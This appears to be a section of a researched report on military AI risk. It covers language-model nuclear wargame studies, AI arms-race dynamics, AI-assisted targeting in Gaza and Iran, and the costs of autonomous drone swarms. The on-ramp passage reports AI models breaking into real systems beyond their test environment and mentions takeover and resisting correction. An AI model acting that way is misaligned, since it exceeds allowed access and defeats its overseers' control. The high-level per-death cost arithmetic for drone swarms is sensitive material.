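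In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had national-security experts and language models play the same crisis between the United States and China, as advisers to the US president. Players could recommend anything from diplomacy to an invasion, but had no nuclear options. They also set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, and different teams received different information about it. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Both experiments used models that are long out of date, but few later studies have included a human comparison.

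### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of 2026, a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, cast the models as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

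On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then sent a public signal of its intended action and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received a description of each option but not the number Payne used to rank it.

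The software also created accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. Jacobs reports this figure as models going further than their own reasoning, but the software caused the accidents.

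The models differed in how their actions departed from their signals. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where the conflict turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents did not adapt. Gemini's actions matched its signals at most half the time, which made its signals hard to trust at any level.

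Deadlines made the largest difference. Nine games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while they advanced. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and used or threatened nuclear weapons at a level it had rarely approached in the open-ended games. Claude's record fell from six wins in six games without a deadline to two in six with one.

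In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, when it was behind with one turn left, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes (attacks on military targets in the disputed area), which it described as "strictly limited". An accident then turned the order into an all-out attack on the enemy's cities.

Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. This is reasonable, but the tournament cannot show that the deadlines themselves caused the difference, because the deadline games also used different stories. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike, and in another, defeat would end the nation's independence. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a third deadline game, about mining rights, so a threat to national survival was not necessary.

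Full strategic attack, the top rung of the escalation ladder, occurred only three times. Two of these attacks were accidents that happened to GPT-5.2, and Gemini launched the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario in which an enemy strike was imminent.

No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, the smallest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest option any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of moves. Even after a nuclear-level move, opponents conceded nothing. They de-escalated about a quarter of the time and otherwise held firm or escalated.

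### What the 95% counts

Most news reports about the tournament gave a figure of 95%, but they disagreed about what it measured. King's College London's statement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 matches, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75%.

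The paper contains both versions of the 95% figure. In 20 of 21 games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. Also in 20 of 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on Payne's scale, a band the paper labels "tactical use". The 75% figure probably comes from looking at each model separately. Claude reached this band in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, an average of 76%.

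However, the "tactical use" band also contains threats. It starts with a limited nuclear strike at 450 and larger strikes at 575 and 725, but the next two rungs, at 850 and 950, are a threat to destroy major cities and a final warning. A model could reach those two rungs without firing anything, and in one game Claude recommended the threat to cities as "staying below actual nuclear use". The band also includes moves that accidents pushed upwards. So in 95% of games at least one side reached 450 or higher, by choice or by accident. The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon cannot be larger, and may well be smaller.

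### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It was a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation and the rest dealt with arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. They varied which real country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure. They gave every version to eight American and Chinese models five times and collected 380,560 responses.

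In the escalation scenarios, the model read about a crisis and recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. It had no opponent and nothing to win. The share of responses recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and almost all of these recommended only a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

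The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8^5). Two officers who ask the same software the same question could therefore brief their commander quite differently. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer. Less randomness would make the answers more repeatable, but it would also hide how close a model was to choosing differently.

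The country the model was advising mattered more. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31% of responses for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some models cited them, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by at most eight percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three of the eight models.

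### Advice that depends on language

Even the language a model reasons in can change its recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, but in one version the country was certain to win without a strike.

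In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. When the country would lose without a strike, the rate was nearly as high in Japanese (90%) as in English (97%). Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

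Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude to reason in Japanese. The launch rate was 37%, compared with 93% when Claude was told to reason at length in English and 40% without that instruction. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences and the millions of lives at stake, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by memories of the atomic bombings, may account for this, but could not inspect the training data. An army that tested such a system only in English would not know how it behaved for an ally who used it in another language.

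### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results range from almost no nuclear use to almost nothing else.

| Test | What was counted | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommending nuclear use in a single answer | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Reaching the "tactical use" band at least once in a game | 17% of games |
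| Payne, deadline | The same | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Recommending a launch against a defenceless rival | 93% to 100% of answers |

Much of this variation must come from the tests, since the model was the same. The tests differed most clearly in what they rewarded. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory. Enough territory won the game, and deaths did not affect the result. The two sides destroyed each other only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Touchent's rules went further by making a launch free of risk, while the benchmark offered no rewards.

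In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran each version just a few times and also let the models write their own moves, so they do not claim to know why their results differed from Payne's.

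Repetition also raises the rate of nuclear use per game. A game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices on average, and a single nuclear strike was enough for it to count as nuclear. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, independently of the others, 47% of such games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98^31). A rate per game will therefore be much higher than a rate per answer, even for identical behaviour. But this explains only part of the gap. At least 268 of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament, about 41%, were on a nuclear rung, compared with 8% to 23% in the benchmark. The lowest nuclear rung in the tournament was milder than an outright threat, so the two figures are not quite equivalent.

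A fixed menu of options can distort the results in either direction. Ten of Payne's 30 options were nuclear, as were two of the benchmark's five. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. In those cases they usually combined or qualified the listed options, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure, so the menu had probably not hidden completely different preferences.

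The framing of a prompt can affect escalation much more than it did in the benchmark. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over Greenland with eight models. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt suggested that the United States might use coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its earlier level.

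The choice of model still matters. In Touchent's version with a needless strike, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in English, while GPT-5.2 always did. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models in general learn to escalate from their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the internet. This explanation is plausible, but a model trained on such data would still escalate only when something in the scenario prompted it, and the results for GPT-5.2 suggest that the rules of the game often do.

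### From games to real decisions

The prompts in these studies made it clear, or easy to infer, that no lives were at stake. The states in Payne's tournament were fictional, and Touchent described the task as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. So a model may recommend a launch in a game but refuse to discuss one when asked directly. That is somewhat reassuring, but an armed force that wanted advice would probably configure its system not to refuse. A model might also behave better when a prompt looks like a test than it would in real use. The existing results do not show which effect is larger.

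It is also unclear whether the models are more warlike than people would be. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But no leader since then has faced a contest in which the side that escalated further gained ground and deaths did not count. People may also behave differently in abstract games than in real crises. Stanford HAI cites a 2021 study which found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery, whose work is discussed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), suspects that such games hide the human suffering of war from the players. If so, the design of the games may explain some of the behaviour that looks like a flaw in AI. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so a rate of 23% might be reckless or close to what a panel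 of generals would choose.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and there is no good reason to expect the exact percentages to carry over. Jensen and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the versions they tested. The models' sensitivity to goals, deadlines and wording is more likely to last, because it appears in several generations of models and in studies with very different designs. Anyone who buys such a system for a military staff would need to test it repeatedly, in the form and languages officers will use.

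These experiments support one step in the path to nuclear war. Under some conditions, a language model will recommend nuclear threats or strikes, and the person asking may not realise how much their phrasing influenced the recommendation. The experiments do not estimate how likely this is in a real crisis, or test whether a commander or president would accept the advice. A leader might ignore advice from software they distrust, or might follow it because they have only six minutes to decide. Jensen and colleagues list experiments with people and models together as future work. Until someone runs them, estimates of how language models affect the risk of nuclear war will rest mostly on judgement.

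## Could an AI arms race lead to great-power war or unsafe AI?

In an arms race, states build up their forces mainly because their rivals are doing the same. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out in a January memorandum to accelerate American "military AI dominance". Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Nobody yet knows how much AI weapons will matter in battle. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, think this uncertainty drives spending because policymakers would rather overestimate the weapons than invest too little. Their rivals then respond to the investment.

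An AI arms race could make war between great powers more likely. It could also lead governments to hand dangerous tasks to AI systems that no one yet understands well, which could end in catastrophe even without a war.

### Cheaper wars

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that autonomous weapons would remove a primary barrier to war, because leaders who send them instead of soldiers would not have to justify soldiers' deaths to voters. Remotely piloted drones already spare the attacker's troops, but each needs an operator and a radio link that an enemy can jam. Autonomous weapons need neither, so a state could use far more of them.

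A simple bargaining model, which the political scientist James Fearon made standard in the 1990s, helps show how much this matters. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points to each. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 points by fighting it. Each therefore expects 50 − 20 = 30 points from war, and both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 30. One state's share can then fall anywhere between 30 and 70, a range of 40 points. If uncrewed weapons cut the losses to 5 points a side, each expects 45 points from war, and the range shrinks to 10 points. Both states still prefer a deal, so smaller losses do not by themselves cause war, but they leave less margin for stubbornness or error.

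The American campaign in Somalia fits the argument. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that by late 2017 the United States had spent more than a decade on covert drone strikes and special-forces raids there. Colin Carroll, who led the introduction of Maven's image-recognition software, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. But the raids put soldiers at risk, so the campaign's low profile may explain its length just as well as the drones do. A campaign against insurgents is also weak evidence of whether a government would attack a state that can strike back.

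Uncrewed aircraft can also make it easier to back down. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Restraint would have been much harder if Iran had killed a pilot. For the same reason, governments may be tempted to send drones where they would not send pilots, and their rivals may be tempted to shoot them down. This could lead to more frequent but less dangerous incidents.

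The 2026 war against Iran is a warning to any leader who expects an air campaign to do them little political harm. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican defeats in the November midterm elections. Iran still attacks US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that use the strait. But these consequences became clear only after the war had begun, so a leader who underestimates them may still start a war.

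### Flash war

On 6 May 2010 an automated trading program began selling about $4.1 billion of American stock-index futures. Its operator had set it to match a fixed share of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' algorithms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, shares lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and they regained most of the losses that afternoon.

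A flash war would be a military version of this feedback loop. In Johnson's imagined flash war over Taiwan, leaders still approved each step. Suppose instead that two rival states let their border defences return fire without waiting for an officer. A faulty sensor on one side reports an attack, and that side's system fires. The other side's system detects a real attack and fires back. The first system now detects a real attack too, and responds with more force. By the time officers trace the original fault, both states have suffered real attacks and have reason for revenge.

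No one can stop two opposing armies at once, the way an exchange could stop every trader in the stock market. A commander who pauses alone risks losing forces.

But the loop starts only if both states have let machines retaliate, and few governments have a reason to do that. The automatic guns that defend ships destroy incoming missiles but do not attack whoever launched them, and they have not started a war. Physical forces also run out of ammunition and take time to move, so a clash between border robots might stop on its own and leave leaders to decide what to do next.

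These brakes are weaker in cyberspace, where an attack can take seconds and can be repeated at almost no cost. Hendrycks and colleagues point to MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency project that leaked in 2014. It would have blocked cyberattacks automatically, and might later have launched its own in return. If AI also helps attackers hide their identity, an automatic system could retaliate against the wrong country. The 2010 crash shows that automated systems can together produce a result that none of their operators wanted, but not how often this would happen between armed forces.

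### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The best evidence on the speed of AI-assisted war comes from Gaza and Iran, where people formally approved the attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes three Israeli targeting tools. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. Where's Daddy? alerts operators when a target's phone enters a particular place, often the family home.

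Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers supply data on people they already suspect and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The software finds traits that the suspects share, which could include belonging to the same chat group as a suspect or often changing phones, and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, the software has no verified examples of people it should not flag.

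The Israeli military describes the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom troops may attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, so outsiders cannot tell how many deaths they contributed to. The evidence on speed is better, because Israeli officers have said publicly that such software lets them generate as many targets in days as they used to in a year.

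American figures are similar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a 20-person team using Maven matched the targeting work of a team of 2,000 in 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Maven also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Planners had prepared the opening list beforehand, so the first day's rate of 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long they had to check each one.

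The strike on the school in Minab shows how speed can allow an old mistake to kill people. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told reporters that the school stood on land that US records still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown new walls and a playground for years. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. The order for an overwhelming first day of strikes then left less time for final checks, and some staff assumed that Maven would flag outdated information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

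The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that the reporting does not show that AI chose the school on its own. The bad record was older than Maven, and a slower process might also have missed the error. People also make fatal mistakes under time pressure without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

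There is little early evidence to support the hope that AI targeting will prevent such errors. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor said they were all farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his account. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven's early use reduced civilian harm, though the number of strikes that relied on it remains classified.

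Both wars show that software can speed up the search for targets much more than people can speed up the checking. They are weaker evidence for a flash war, because neither involved two armed forces with comparable systems reacting to each other. Faster targeting also did not end the Iran war quickly. The war continues, although US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month and their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

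### Misjudging new forces

It is hard to judge the strength of an army that has just reorganised around AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that rich states can afford more technology but do not always adopt it best, so a smaller rival could quickly narrow the gap. Governments may then disagree about who would win a war.

In the bargaining example, suppose each state thinks its new software gives it a 60% chance of victory, though they cannot both be right. If each side would lose 20 points by going to war, each expects to end up with 40, and a deal is possible. If each would lose only 5, each expects 55, and no division of 100 points can satisfy both. Overconfidence and weapons that reduce these losses can therefore combine to cause a war, even when neither would do so alone.

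Steven Feldstein, a former US official, sees something like this in the Iran war. He told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the theory failed. A month before the attack, Hegseth had promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. But American leaders also misjudged Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, so AI may have added little to a familiar overconfidence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that governments cannot fully learn from exercises how AI weapons will perform, and so may look for real conflicts in which to test them.

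Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. If each state distrusts its untested software and puts its chance of victory at 40%, each expects only 35 points from a war with small losses, and the room for a deal grows from 10 points to 30. The wars in Ukraine and Iran give every other government evidence of what these weapons can and cannot do. New technology makes war more likely through this mechanism only when it makes leaders too optimistic, and official enthusiasm for AI is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

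### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state might start a war because it expects to be much weaker later. In AI policy, this fear centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. Some strategists think the first state to control AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks that follow from this belief.

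Suppose two equally matched states are in a dispute over something worth 100 points, and each would lose 5 points by going to war. One state will complete AGI next year and would then have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 85 points from fighting, so it would never concede more than 15 to its rival. The rival can expect 45 points from fighting now, so it has reason to attack even though both governments agree on every number. The state with AGI could promise not to exploit its lead, but nobody could hold it to the promise.

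No state appears to have started a war over a rival's lead in AI. The closest precedents concern nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

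Fear of nuclear retaliation is the best reason to expect similar restraint between great powers. If the weaker state would lose 100 points in a war now instead of 5, fighting is worth −50 to it, and even the worst terms next year would be better. This restraint would weaken if leaders believed that a rival's AGI could soon find and destroy their missiles, because waiting would then also mean losing their nuclear deterrent.

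Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being first would bring such dominance. A small lead may not be enough, because military power still depends on factories that can build weapons in large numbers. Competitors might also steal the leading model, and AI companies cannot currently keep out a determined state. A government that can steal its rival's AI has less reason to bomb the data centre. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a government that fears subjugation to consider sabotage and missile strikes as well as theft, so it might attack over a lead that would never have been decisive.

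### Less testing and more dependence

Competition can make AI more dangerous even if no war follows. The Pentagon's new strategy calls for the armed forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A board can waive non-statutory requirements, including some on testing. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers the department would treat as operational risks.

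Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the armed forces adopt AI rather than by whether it works. Testers may still complete the important checks under a deadline, and a new model may be safer than the one it replaces. But if a fault takes three months to find, a 30-day deadline means soldiers will be using the system before anyone knows about the fault.

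Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more general version of this point. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Tests that find a system unsafe also help little unless the government or company is willing and able to delay it, and in a race, delay looks like losing. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers learn more from advanced systems and can use them as assistants. That may be true of technical problems, but governments would still have to negotiate treaties and pass laws.

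Once armed forces depend on a system, they may also refuse to give it up. Hours before the first strikes on Iran, the Trump administration announced a ban on government use of Anthropic's products. The company had clashed with the military over using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military had six months to phase out Claude, and kept using it for the war during that time. According to the Washington Post, the administration was ready to use government powers to keep the technology if Anthropic's chief executive ordered the military to stop using it. A developer may therefore be unable to withdraw a system in wartime that it considers unsafe for the task.

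### The on-ramp argument

Hendrycks and colleagues describe autonomous weapons as an "on-ramp" to worse catastrophes. The danger is that armed forces gradually give machines the weapons, speed and authority that would make a later accident, theft or loss of control much more destructive. They do not think the weapons are necessarily catastrophic in themselves.

Militaries could hand decisions over to AI through a series of individually sensible steps. An AI system proves better than people at a narrow task, as one did in 2020 when it beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Commanders use it, combat becomes faster, and waiting for human approval starts to cause dangerous delays. Rivals automate for the same reason. Each side might prefer less automation, but neither trusts the other to hold back. When more capable and less predictable systems arrive, they take over roles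 in which humans have already stopped checking every decision.

Offensive cyber tools are an early example of the problem. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real computer systems outside the test environment. A military model with stronger tools and permission to attack could make a similar mistake on a rival's network.

States have sometimes turned back from a type of weapon, as when most of them renounced biological and chemical weapons, so turning back may be easier than the metaphor of an on-ramp suggests. The software in a small attack drone also has little in common with an AI system that could plan a campaign or resist correction. A navy that lets a gun shoot down missiles automatically has not committed itself to automating its strategy. Narrow and strategic uses are less separate when armed forces use general-purpose models like Claude,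 because a single upgrade can bring new abilities to every task the model performs.

Hendrycks and colleagues use an example to explain why leaders might continue anyway. Suppose a government believes that automating its weapons carries a 10% risk of human extinction, but that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation would prevent defeat, the government will choose it even if it considers defeat only a ninth as bad as extinction. Its rival can reason the same way. If both automate and the risks are independent, the chance of extinction rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²), and neither side may gain an advantage.

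### Should a state race if its rival might?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The table shows one state's payoffs in arbitrary units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 | 2 |

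They argue that advocates of racing underestimate its dangers, such as AI takeover, preventive war and nuclear instability, so they lower each state's payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Both states are then worse off in a race, but each still gains by racing. It earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore depends on their doubts about a decisive advantage. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner cannot dominate anyone and still faces the risks of unsafe AI, holding back becomes the better response to a rival that also holds back. Each government would then race only if it expected the other to. Credible signals and inspections could help prevent a race, whereas in the original dilemma each side would have a reason to cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a state should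 do if its rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unjustified and that a state's own choices affect what its rival does.

A race makes that better outcome harder to reach. It encourages secrecy, so governments know less about each other's systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that policymakers may resist rules at home for fear of losing an advantage abroad. Rivals can still agree on some measures, such as the planned US-Chinese channel for discussing AI incidents, but that channel does not limit how powerful the systems can become. Such a limit would require each side to give up something it hopes to gain.

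### Deterrence and the demand for reliable weapons

Supporters of rapid military adoption of AI think that falling behind is the greater danger. An aggressor may attack a state whose forces look slow and outdated, and Al Majalla reports that American officials now regard delay as a threat to American deterrence. The bargaining example gives this view some support. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 100 points, and the victor in a war would take all of it. An aggressor that has a 50% chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 5 points in the fighting expects 45 points from a war, only slightly less than the 50 it already has. If better defences cut its chance of winning to 30%, it expects only 25 points, which makes attacking much less attractive.

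But the defender would now win 70% of the time and could expect 65 points from starting a war itself. Military strength that deters the other side can also tempt its owner to attack, unless it is useful only for defence. Nor does deterrence prevent malfunctions. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote, calls it "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

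Armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable AI, because soldiers and commanders directly suffer the consequences when it fails. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US Army War College, warn that a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that unreliable systems can cause friendly fire. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies.

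This incentive is strongest for faults that lose battles and weaker for faults that kill civilians or alarm a rival, because an army can still win despite those. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools and so do not get them. Before the Iran war, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%. At Central Command, which carried out the Minab strike, the civilian-protection team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-protection staff reviewed the school site before the strike, though it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

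## Could AI-enabled weapons kill on a global scale?

AI helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in a month, but people still loaded the bombs, flew the aircraft and approved the strikes. Killing ten times as many people this way would take roughly ten times as many crews. Nuclear weapons don't have this limit, because a handful of people can kill millions with them. The same might be true of swarms of small autonomous weapons, and of a contagious disease made with AI's help.

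### What the operator limits

A small attack drone of the kind common in Ukraine usually has a pilot, who watches video from the drone and steers it into its target. Suppose a pilot can fly ten missions a day and half of them kill one person each. Killing a million people in one day would take 200,000 trained pilots flying two million missions. If software finds the target and steers, the attacker needs people only to build, transport and launch the drones. One crew could launch thousands at once, so the supply of drones, rather than soldiers, would limit the size of the attack.

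This matters less if the attacker is patient, because on the same assumptions about 550 pilots could fly two million missions in a year, and a global catastrophe can unfold over several years. But a slow campaign gives victims time to flee or fight back and pilots time to refuse. Mass killing does not require advanced technology. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with machetes and small arms, but they needed a very large number of willing participants. With autonomous weapons, a much smaller group could kill as many people faster.

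The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, made the idea famous in 2017 with a short fictional film about "slaughterbots". In the film, a drone weighing about 100 grams recognises a particular person, flies to their head and explodes. Terrorists then send a swarm of these drones into a university.

Reports disagree on how widely armed forces use autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, from a charity that advises donors, calls slaughterbots a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields and mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto a soldier's face and then fires. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) have every reason to stress the danger, yet they describe independent drone strikes in only a few conflict zones and no widespread use.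 Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as autonomous, since some drones steer themselves only for the last few seconds, after a pilot has picked the target.

### The price of a million deaths

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, has estimated what a swarm attack would cost. Maas and colleagues (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set out the calculation. A mass-produced slaughterbot might cost as little as $100. If half of them succeed, the attacker needs two for each death, which costs $200. Aguirre doubles this to pay for delivery:

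cost per death = 2 × $100 ÷ 0.5 = $400

A swarm of 200,000 drones could therefore kill 100,000 people for $40 million, or $400 per death. By comparison, Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, according to Founders Pledge.

| Deaths | Drones needed if half succeed | Cost at $400 per death | Cost at $1,000 per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | $100 million |
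| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| 10 million | 20 million | $4 billion | $10 billion |

The Ukrainian figure might be too high or too low for an attack on civilians. Soldiers at the front wear armour, live in dugouts and jam drones' radio links, so they should be harder to kill than people on a city street. But Ukraine's drones fly only a short way to reach them, and the figure comes without a breakdown, so it may leave out pilots, scouts and failed missions.

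Both columns also leave out a probable rise in the cost per victim as an attack goes on. After the first hour, people would stay indoors, close their windows and turn off the lights, and drones that arrived later would be much less effective. But even if the true cost were ten times higher than in the last column, a large state could afford to kill a million people.

### Can anyone build enough drones?

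Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could make enough of these weapons for a global-scale attack within about a decade. They cited a 2019 estimate by the defence information company Janes that governments worldwide would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following ten years. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected 9.6 million by 2030. Maas and colleagues accepted that such an attack might become possible if all the factories making consumer drones switched to weapons.

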